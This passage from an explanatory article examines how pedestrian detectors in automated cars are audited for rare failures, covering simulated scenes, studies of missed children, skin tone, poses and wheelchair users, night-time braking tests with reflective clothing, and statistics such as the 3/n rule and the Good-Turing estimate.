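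The 85% agreement that Leclerc and colleagues measured may not hold for a better model. The classifier in the *3DB* test got 30% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong, so it had many genuine failures to find. Suppose that a detector misses in simulation everyone it would miss in reality, plus 5% of the people it would otherwise find, because the pictures are artificial. If it misses 20% of a group in reality, then 1,000 rendered people will produce 200 genuine misses and 40 false ones, so 83% of the misses are genuine. If it misses only 1% in reality, they will produce 10 genuine misses and about 50 false ones, so only 17% are genuine. As detectors improve, auditors therefore have to check a larger share of simulated failures against reality.

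Different simulators can also give different results. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated a search for dangerous situations in two commercial simulators, using the same pedestrian detection system. The same scenarios produced notably different safety violations and different movements of the cars and pedestrians. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore runs each scenario in several simulators during the search and discards failures that appear in only one. This removes many false failures with little effort. But it may also discard a real weakness that only one simulator renders well enough to reveal, and it keeps false failures caused by a flaw that all the simulators share.

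Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to choose which tests to run with a real car on a track. A track test for pedestrians could use a dummy, as Thatcham did after the Tempe crash. Track testing is too slow for thousands of scenes, but an auditor could stage the 20 most serious failures from a simulation. There is less evidence of this kind for unusual pedestrians than for household objects. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, list testing on new real images as a next step.

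### When the generator has the same gap

A generator also learns from examples, so it may have coverage gaps too. If few of its training images show wheelchair users, it may draw them badly or replace them with more familiar figures. A detector can miss a badly drawn figure even if it would detect a real wheelchair user. Replacement is worse for an audit, because the detector finds the familiar figure and the auditor concludes that it can detect wheelchair users.

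Azer and Flohr (2026), in *BodyBridge*, studied a closely related problem that arises when engineers use a network to redraw simulated driving scenes as realistic video. The network usually receives the distance to each point in the scene, or a box for each person, but these don't fully determine how a person's limbs are positioned or which way the person is facing. The new video can therefore look convincing but show a different pose from the one the engineer chose.

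Azer and Flohr measured such changes by comparing the simulator's record of each person's joints with the joints that another program found in the new video. They used 600 clips with 16,217 views of people. Among people within 15 metres, 27% fewer ended up facing the wrong way when the network was also given a map of each person's body surface than when it wasn't, and the share of joints in roughly the right place was 22% higher.

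If the network turned around a wheelchair user who was meant to be moving backwards, the video would show an ordinary wheelchair user moving forwards. A detector or path predictor could then pass without being tested on the intended case. Azer and Flohr did not compare common and rare poses, so their results don't show that such errors affect people in rare poses more.

Evidence from portrait editing points towards that conclusion. *From Deception to Perception* (2025), which altered faces to study bias, notes that an editing network may produce unnatural results on pictures very different from those it was trained on. An editor may also change something the user wanted to keep. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) set out to measure this by comparing 5,040 edited portraits with their sources to see whether the person's skin had become lighter or stereotyped features had replaced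 their own.

People can check the pictures before giving them to a detector, as human evaluators did for the synthetic wheelchair users in *WheelPose* (2024). Evaluators of such pictures should ideally include someone who uses a wheelchair, since an engineer may not notice when the hands are in the wrong place on the wheels.

### Waymo's generated scenes

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, uses generated scenes to test its driving system. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a network that produces camera images and lidar measurements. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, add or move other road users, or start from an ordinary dashcam video. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

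A generator trained only on Waymo's own drives could share the gaps in those recordings. Waymo built its generator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model already trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and says this lets it explore situations its cars have never recorded. The broader training is a good reason to expect more variety, but less so for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no laser measurements. Waymo added lidar output through further training, so if its cars have never scanned an inflatable dinosaur costume, the generated laser reflections from one may be largely guesswork.

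Waymo describes the scenes as realistic but publishes no figures comparing how the system behaves in them with how it behaves in matching real scenes. It also doesn't report how many unusual pedestrians it has generated or how many of them the system missed. Outsiders therefore can't use the examples to estimate a miss rate, or tell whether the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume exposed a weakness in the system.

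## Larger studies and the dispute over cause, 2021 to 2026

Outside researchers mostly test public detectors on photographs of real streets rather than on generated scenes. The photographs in Brandão's 2019 test included only about 41 children. Researchers have since labelled hundreds and tried newer detectors, and they still find that detectors miss children far more often than adults. They disagree about whether this happens because the training data contain few children or because children look small in pictures, whatever the data contain.

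### Eight detectors and 591 children

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors on street pictures from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. The study later appeared in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. Two annotators labelled people as child or adult and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The table shows results from the study's October 2024 version.

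| Detector | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

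With 591 children, chance could move one detector's miss rate for children by about 4 points either way, much less than any gap in the table. The eight results are not independent, because all the detectors were tested on the same children. But the children came from four sets of pictures, and in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and set, the detector missed children significantly more often than adults.

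The first four detectors detect many kinds of object, while the last four specialise in pedestrians. The specialists have smaller gaps but miss more adults and more children. CSP has the smallest gap and misses half of the children.

### Children at night

On average, the detectors missed 18.8% of adults and 41.3% of children by day, and 37.7% of adults and 63.2% of children at night. The average gap between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night, both larger than the overall gap of 20.14. Judging from the overall rates, about 26% of the adults were in night pictures but only 12% of the children. Darkness therefore raised the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, which narrowed the overall gap.

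Whether darkness widens the gap is less clear. The night pictures contain only about 71 children, so a 3-point increase amounts to about two more missed children. RetinaNet's gap grew by almost 14 points at night, but three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors had a smaller gap at night than by day. The detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night, so the relative gap shrank.

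The result for women is based on many more people. Li and colleagues found almost no difference between women and men by day, but at night the detectors missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Women are shorter on average, which could explain part of the nighttime gap if height matters more in the dark.

### From 7.52 points to 0.44

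The first version of the study, from August 2023, was titled "Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street". It reported that the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. In later versions, the age gap is similar, at 20.14 points, but the skin-tone gap is only 0.44 points.

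The remaining difference is also in the opposite direction. In the October 2024 version of *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors had a statistically significant gap, between 2.2 and 3.9 percentage points, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. The introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, even though its next point gives the gap as 0.44 percentage points.

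An average over eight detectors can depend heavily on one or two of them. If six detectors had no gap and two had gaps of 30 points, the average gap would be 7.5 points. The results for each detector are therefore worth reading before the average.

The new figure also agrees better with earlier evidence. The 3,513 people with skin-tone labels are the ones Wilson and colleagues had labelled in BDD100K's training pictures. In those pictures, detectors did slightly better on darker-skinned people at the usual 50% overlap. All 3,513 people appear large in the picture, so neither study shows how well detectors detect people of different skin tones at a distance.

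King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), carried the study's first figures. Its headline referred to driverless cars, although the study had tested research software. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the release that manufacturers don't disclose details of their pedestrian detection. But she argued that they usually build on the same open-source systems, and was "quite sure" that they had the same problems. The release also reported that the bias against darker-skinned people increased in poor light. In the later version of the study, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people 3.2 points more often at night, a difference that was not significant.

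Researchers also continued to cite the first result. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cited the 2023 version as evidence that older detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin.

### Too few examples or too few pixels

King's College London named the training pictures as a major cause, because they show more people with light skin than with dark skin. But the study now shows little difference to explain, since the detectors found both groups about equally often, even though lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by more than three to one in the labelled pictures from BDD100K. A group can be much less common than another and still have enough examples for detectors to learn from.

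Li and colleagues suggested a different cause for the age gap. They plotted the sizes of the labelled boxes and found that children tended to have small boxes, as did the people whom all the detectors missed.

A hypothetical detector shows how size alone could produce a gap. It misses 5% of people who look tall in the picture and 40% of people who look short, whatever their age. If 20% of adults and 70% of children look short, it misses 12% of adults and 29.5% of children. This gap of 17.5 points disappears when we compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. Plots of box sizes suggest that something like this happens in real detectors, but we can't tell from them how many of the 20 points it accounts for.

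Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children had distorted their result. They removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap stayed at about 21 points. This was nearly certain to happen, because a random fifth of the adults will have about the same miss rate as all of them. The check changed only the test pictures, and researchers would have to change the training pictures to learn whether a shortage of children in training causes the gap.

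Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels is the right way to find the cause, but it understates the danger to children. A child who appears as tall as an adult in the image is standing closer to the camera. For safety, we need to compare a child and an adult at the same distance from the car, where the child's smaller size is part of the risk.

### Fog, distance and the other people in the picture

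Pathiraja and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to control some of these factors. They tested DETR, a detector trained on MS COCO, in a simulated town where every pedestrian in a run had the same body. They used ten bodies and five levels of fog, with about 1,000 pictures per run. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on children.

The detection gap between children and adults generally narrowed as the fog thickened. When a detector misses nearly everyone in dense fog, there is little room for a gap, so the narrowing does not rule out the idea that poor visibility hurts detection of children more.

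The gap disappeared for people close to the car. This supports the view that the main problem is children's small size in the picture, since nearby children appear larger. However, the study measured the detector's average confidence in the people it found, which left out anyone it missed. The simulated children also came from only three models and might not run or bend down as real children do.

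The same researchers found that comparisons by skin tone in real photographs can depend on who else is in the photograph. They used FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs labeled for skin tone on a ten-step scale. Over the whole collection, DETR found the lightest-skinned people most often and the darkest-skinned least often. When the researchers kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR found darker-skinned people more often, but it still gave higher confidence scores to the lighter-skinned people it found.

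In pictures that annotators had marked as dimly lit, DETR did about equally well on people with lighter and darker skin. It did better on lighter skin in well-lit pictures. If dark skin were simply harder to see in the dark, the opposite should have happened. Pictures also differ in crowding, distance and clothing, and a simple comparison between groups cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of skin tone.

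### Common poses that detectors miss

Poses provide a better test of whether rarity is the problem, because the numbers are so large. Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted their 194,909 pedestrians by joint position. A program measured the angles at the knees and elbows, and existing labels recorded which way each person faced. The table shows the average over eight detectors, including 2025 versions of YOLOv12, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

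| People missed more often | Share of all pedestrians | Compared with | Share of all pedestrians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | 38.9% | Legs apart or bent | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| Arms straight | 74.7% | At least one elbow bent | 25.3% | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | 31.3% | Seen from the front | 38.6% | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | 31.3% | Seen from the back | 30.1% | 6.3 |

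Detectors miss the less common leg pose more often, as they would if rarity explained these gaps. But for arms, they more often miss the common pose, which three-quarters of pedestrians have. They also find people seen from the back most reliably, though that is the least common of the three orientations. These shares describe the test pictures, but street pictures used for training probably have similar ones.

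Size does not explain the gaps either. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the comparison using only people more than 110 pixels tall, each gap changed by less than 1.5 points and none changed direction. In the study of simulated construction workers by Agarwal and colleagues, most of the gap for crouching figures also remained after the researchers matched the figures for height. An outline with legs apart may be easier to distinguish from a lamppost than one with legs together.

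However, even the rarest pose in the table has almost 50,000 examples. The results show that frequency isn't decisive among common poses, but they provide little evidence about a pose with five examples or none.

Partly hidden people are also harder to detect, especially when the lower body is hidden. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A car or low wall that hides someone's knees usually hides the feet too, so the detector loses much of the outline.

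This difficulty depends partly on the detector. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.9 points for YOLOv12-X, a general detector, but by only 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN, which had been trained on pictures of pedestrians. Both detectors processed the same people, so the pictures must have contained enough information to find many of those YOLOv12-X missed. Part of the difference may come from how the two detectors assign confidence scores.

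### How much of the gap more data closes

Changing the training data tests the explanation more directly. When Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned people three times the weight in the loss, the gap in average precision shrank by only about a fifth. Khoshkdahan and colleagues instead trained YOLOv12-S, a smaller general detector, for another 25 passes through CityPersons. The table shows the gaps in miss rate before and after this extra training, at a threshold of 0.75.

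| Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Arms straight, compared with bent | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Side view, compared with front | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Side view, compared with back | 7.7 | 11.5 |

The extra training closed a little under half of the gaps for legs and arms. At a threshold of 0.5, it reduced the effect of a hidden left ankle from 39.1 points to 27.7. But the two gaps for side views grew by about half, and people seen from the side are often crossing the road. An engineer who had measured only the gaps for legs and arms would have thought the new detector was fairer in general.

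The overall miss rate fell from 62.0% to 56.8% at a threshold of 0.75 but rose from 19.8% to 22.9% at 0.25. A change in confidence scores could therefore explain some of the changes in the gaps.

This experiment added ordinary street pictures rather than more examples of the people the detector missed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. To isolate it, engineers need a control group, as in the retraining experiment by Gao and colleagues. To study the age gap, they could train one detector with 5,000 additional children and another with 5,000 additional adults who appear equally small in the images. If the gap fell from 20 points to 8 with the children and to 14 with the adults, 6 of the 12 points of improvement would be due to adding children rather than adults. They should repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

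Even with a clear result, both explanations could be true. A detector generally needs more examples to learn a difficult distinction than an easy one. Two hundred examples might be plenty for adults standing in daylight but far too few for children running between parked cars at dusk. Children could therefore be both hard to see and too rare in the training data, in which case more examples would help as long as the images contained enough detail.

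### Datasets of people with mobility aids

Hidden legs cause many misses, so we might expect detectors to have trouble with wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and partly behind a frame. Tests on the simulated street in *DiverSim* gave some support for this. Measuring it on real people requires far more examples of wheelchair users than driving datasets contain, so several groups have deliberately collected more.

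An early collection, the Mobility Aid dataset, contains more than 17,000 images with depth measurements. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) lists its contents as 6,458 wheelchair users and 8,371 people without an aid, along with people who use crutches or walking frames or push someone else's wheelchair. Wheelchair users make up about a fifth of the labels. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that all the images come from indoor places such as hospitals. A detector trained on them is given many examples of wheelchairs but none of headlights, rain or parked cars, and may learn to associate wheelchairs with corridors.

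Another dataset described in the same paper has 5,819 images with separate labels for people and their aids. Software matches each aid to a person by how close they are. This lets engineers add a new kind of aid without collecting images of every combination of person and aid, but in a crowd the software could match a wheelchair to the wrong person.

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) moved outdoors and studied volunteers using wheelchairs, canes and walkers. Their nine classes distinguish people pushing an empty wheelchair from those pushing an occupied one, and label the pusher and the seated person both separately and together. They compared seven detectors on these classes, and YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN did best. The results help engineers choose a detector for people with mobility aids, but they don't measure how often an ordinary pedestrian detector, or a car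 on the road, misses them. The classes also don't record the direction of travel, so the counts would not show whether anyone in a wheelchair moved backwards, although volunteers could easily act this out.

Wheelchairs vary a great deal in frame, propulsion and accessories. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 pictures for testing only. They trained three convolutional networks on pictures from another source, as well as a small classifier that used the output of an unchanged vision-language model. The convolutional networks did well on clear pictures but much worse on strongly blurred ones. The task was to name the type of wheelchair so that an automated vehicle can accommodate it, which is harder than detecting that a person is there. The pictures also come from only 192 groups of shots, so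 they provide fewer than 467 independent examples.

Other sensors may make people easier to see without solving the problem of rare examples. A thermal camera can pick up a warm body in the dark, but it still needs a trained detector. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) mentions a study by Kim and colleagues in which detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras generalised poorly because of imbalanced training data.

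That paper is mainly about a later stage of driving, the decision to yield to a pedestrian. Its benchmark tests whether language models and vision-language models choose to yield, a decision in which human drivers have known racial and gender biases. If a car yields to some people less often, a count of collisions or near misses could look like a gap in detection even if the detector found everyone.

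### Reflective clothing on the test track

Tests on a closed track measure the performance of the whole car, including its sensors, detector and brakes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers recognise the movements of a person walking.

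The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its 53 trials. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows the percentage of its speed that the Mazda lost before impact when its headlights were on low beam. A value of 100% would mean that it avoided the mannequin.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
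| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More light helped when the mannequin wore plain black, so darkness was part of the problem. But darkness can't explain the last row, where the car didn't respond at all after strips were added to the same black clothing under the same lamps. Under street lamps, the Honda slowed for a mannequin in plain black or white, but it didn't respond to the strips or the reflective jacket at any level of lighting.

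AAA, the American motoring association, tested four cars using a mannequin dressed in the shirt and trousers that road workers wear, which combine fluorescent cloth with reflective material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports how many times each car avoided the mannequin in five runs at 40 km/h.

| Car | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing |
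|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Across all four cars, clothing made almost no difference at night, with 12 successes out of 20 in ordinary clothing and 13 in high-visibility clothing. The Honda, however, gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with high-visibility clothing, compared with two successes in ordinary clothing. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance. The complete lack of response is more convincing alongside the IIHS tests, in which another Honda model also failed to respond to reflective clothing.

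In 2019, AAA ran the same night test on earlier versions of these four cars, and none of them avoided the mannequin or even braked in any of 16 runs. The task was evidently possible with low beams on a dark road. Manufacturers have since changed both sensors and software, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from better training data.

### What a track test reveals about training data

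A track test records only how the car reacts, and different faults can produce the same reaction. In daylight, the Tesla warned its driver about the mannequin in ordinary clothing in all five runs but never braked automatically. In three runs it slowed enough to avoid the mannequin after the driver lifted off the accelerator, and in the other two it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h. AAA attributes the lack of automatic braking to this slowing, but that doesn't explain the two collisions. The warnings show that the car had detected something in its path, so more pictures of pedestrians might not have helped.

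When a car neither warns the driver nor brakes, as happened with the Hondas, it is more likely that the system failed to recognise the mannequin. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have perceived the bright strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. They do not determine whether the hardware was inadequate or the algorithms could not handle an unfamiliar appearance. Strips that reflect the headlights might overexpose part of the camera image, and then new training pictures from the same camera would help only a little. Alternatively, the training data might contain few people with reflective strips on their limbs.

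The Accord's success by day rules out a simple version of the second explanation, that it could not recognise anyone in high-visibility clothing. The training data could still have too few examples of such clothing at night, or the camera's exposure could be at fault. The manufacturer could tell these apart by checking the recorded images, counting similar people in the training data, and retraining the detector with more of them. An outsider can only narrow the possibilities, by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing the reflective strips with plain white ones of the same size. If the car still failed, glare would be a less likely cause.

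IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) notes that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. According to Kidd and Spivey, earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. The average therefore offers little reassurance to road workers and emergency crews. Their work clothes usually have reflective strips on fluorescent cloth rather than on black, so the IIHS results may not apply to them directly. However, the Accord failed on that combination too.

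Kidd and Spivey also warn that manufacturers may design their systems narrowly around the test mannequins, which are built to the same specifications for testing organisations around the world. If they do, a car that reliably stops for the standard mannequin has passed something close to a held-out test. They recommend varying the mannequins' clothing, though manufacturers that know the new outfits in advance could tune their systems to those as well.

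## How much testing rules out a rare failure

Track tests usually consist of a few runs. AAA ran each car five times per outfit, and a car that fails one time in five would avoid the mannequin in all five runs about a third of the time. An auditor can use statistics to work out how many runs without a failure would be convincing, and to estimate roughly how often a car will meet a kind of pedestrian that nobody has recorded yet.

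### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a detector misses a share p of wheelchair users, and an auditor tests it on n of them, chosen independently. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 300 trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

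Even a detector that meets the target may well miss someone during the test. One that misses 0.5% of wheelchair users has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the auditor then needs about 470 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 pictures show only ten wheelchair users, and the detector's success depends mostly on the person, the auditor has closer to ten trials than 300. Ten trials without a miss can rule out only miss rates above 26%. Similarly, a thousand cars that share software do not provide a thousand independent trials when the same event affects them all. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman gives the example of a power cut that puts out all the traffic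 lights.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine bounds for separate subgroups. If a detector passes 300 trials without a miss in each of 20 equally common subgroups, averaging the 20 bounds gives 1%, but the 6,000 trials together bound the average miss rate at 0.05%. An auditor should use 0.05% as the bound on the average miss rate and 1% as the bound for each subgroup.

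### Finding 300 people in a rare subgroup

If a subgroup makes up one pedestrian in 10,000, a random sample needs about 3 million pedestrians to include 300 from that subgroup. The 194,909 pedestrians that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used would include about 19. If a detector found all 19, its miss rate in the subgroup could still be as high as 15%.

Targeted collection makes the task far smaller. The shares in this table are invented, apart from the one in 10,000.

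| Where the auditor looks | Share in the subgroup | Pedestrians to check for 300 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random street recordings | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Streets near a hospital | 1 in 500 | 150,000 |
| Results of an image search | 1 in 4 | 1,200 |
| Recruited volunteers | All | 300 |

At ten seconds per person, checking 3 million people takes more than 8,000 hours, and checking 1,200 takes a little over three.

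As with simulated scenes, the auditor still needs random street recordings to estimate how common the subgroup is. If one in 10,000 pedestrians belongs to the subgroup and the detector misses at most 1% of the subgroup, these misses affect at most one pedestrian in a million.

Targeted samples can also be too easy. An image search returns only the wheelchair users its network recognises, and a detector may have trouble with the same people the search misses. Volunteers may all come on a dry afternoon. The 1% bound then applies only to people who are easy to find or willing to take part.

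The bound also does not apply to a smaller group within the subgroup. If 2% of wheelchair users travel backwards, a sample of 300 wheelchair users will include about six who do. Even if the detector finds all six, it could still miss 39% of wheelchair users who travel backwards.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The 3/n rule requires an auditor to name the subgroup first. A method from the 1950s estimates how much is missing from a sample without naming it. The statistician I. J. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered a random sample of N animals in which n₁ species appear exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

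n₁ / N

Good credits the formula to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. We can see why it works by removing one animal from the sample at random. Its species will be missing from the rest of the sample only if it was the sole member of that species, which is true of n₁ of the N animals.

In an invented log of 1,000 pedestrians, sorted by what each person is carrying, pushing or using, 820 have nothing, 130 have bags, 25 have prams, 11 have bicycles and two are in wheelchairs. The other 12 are each the only one of their kind, such as someone carrying a ladder. The estimated chance that the next pedestrian will be of a kind that isn't in the log is therefore 12/1,000, or about one in 83.

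The answer depends on how the auditor defines a kind. Suppose that in the same log, one wheelchair user, one person with a pram and one person with a bicycle appeared at night. Everyone else in those three groups appeared by day.

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next pedestrian is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| With or without an object | 0 | 0% |
| By object | 12 | 1.2% |
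| By object, and by day or night | 16 | 1.6% |
| Every individual is a separate kind | 1,000 | 100% |

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, observed this effect in recordings from body-worn motion sensors. They sorted 1,533 short recordings by activity, which gave 14 kinds, then also by the sensor's tilt, which gave 44, and then by how vigorous the movement was, which gave 78. With each finer division, a larger share of the same recordings belonged to kinds with too few examples. In another set of recordings, divided more finely still, about 95% belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. That figure depends on the chosen divisions as much as on the data. Pal and colleagues also took each kind's share of the sample as its true share. This sets the share of any unseen kind to zero, so their results measure scarce kinds rather than missing ones.

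An auditor should therefore settle the definitions before counting. The definitions should cover anything that might affect the detector, but nobody can be sure what that includes.

The estimate can also be wrong by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at slightly over 0.6/n, where n is the sample size. For 1,000 pedestrians, that corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate in the example, though most data give smaller errors. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same formula for deciding when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 user reports, the mean estimate was 8.1%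 and the true mean was 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of samples.

They add that the data must record real encounters, each as often as it happened. This is a serious obstacle for driving datasets, because cleaning tends to remove the records that the formula counts. If engineers delete the 12 odd pedestrians as noise, the estimate falls to zero. The formula can also mislead in simulation. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies it to program-generated test inputs to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. Applied to simulated pedestrians, it would estimate how much variety the simulator has left to produce, which may be far less than the variety on a street.

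The detector also won't necessarily miss a new kind of pedestrian. For 1.2% of people in the example, the log provides no evidence of whether the detector would find or miss them.

### How many miles demonstrate safety

Companies often point to the distance their cars have driven, which avoids defining kinds of pedestrian. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The first row of the table follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million.

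| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

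The last row also assumes that the fleet should have an 80% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Today's fleets are larger, and according to IIHS, Waymo's mileage without a human driver grew to 20.9 million in Phoenix alone in 2024. But a company accumulates miles without a human driver after it has put its system into use, so it can't use them to justify that decision.

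The totals are also based on all road deaths. For a group that accounts for 1% of those deaths, the benchmark is 100 times lower, so the same calculation gives 27.5 billion miles without a death in that group.

Some safety engineers thought Kalra and Paddock had made the task look harder than it is. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would need only about a million miles. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. This is a good argument for the people in the car, but seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians. A crash rate also mostly reflects common events, such as minor collisions between cars, so it reveals little about pedestrians in unusual situations.

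*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to the same list, objects that nobody develops a car without taking precautions, so a company starts with some evidence of safety and test miles only have to add to it. It concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that how confident we can be after safe driving depends heavily on how confident we were before.

### Many surprises, each of them rare

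In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argues that even an enormous test may leave most of the danger in place. He compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a surprise once every million miles that it handles unsafely, and a company drives a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Different surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
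| Average distance between encounters with each one | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share found in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the company meets about 1,000 surprises and fixes almost as many separate problems. About 99,000 remain, so the cars are barely safer than before. Nearly all the risk comes from surprises that each contribute only a little.

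The Good-Turing estimate can help a company work out which of the two cases applies. It estimates the chance that the next surprise will be new from the share of surprises seen only once. In the first case, the company would meet each surprise about ten times, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 would appear once, so the estimate would be 99%. Companies could publish this figure without revealing the failures.

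Koopman does not claim to know how heavy the real tail is. He puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the 2018 slides, and in his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he says only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one surprise. Retraining often helps with related cases too, as it did for the image classifier that Gao and colleagues retrained. If each fix removed 50 related surprises, the company in the second world could eliminate about half of the total.

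Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives reasons to expect a heavy tail. Rare situations are often new combinations of ordinary things, and there are far more combinations than things. For example, a person leaning on the pole of a stop sign looks similar to a road worker holding one, but a car should wait for the worker to turn the sign. Yellow raincoats are not rare in the rain, but Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

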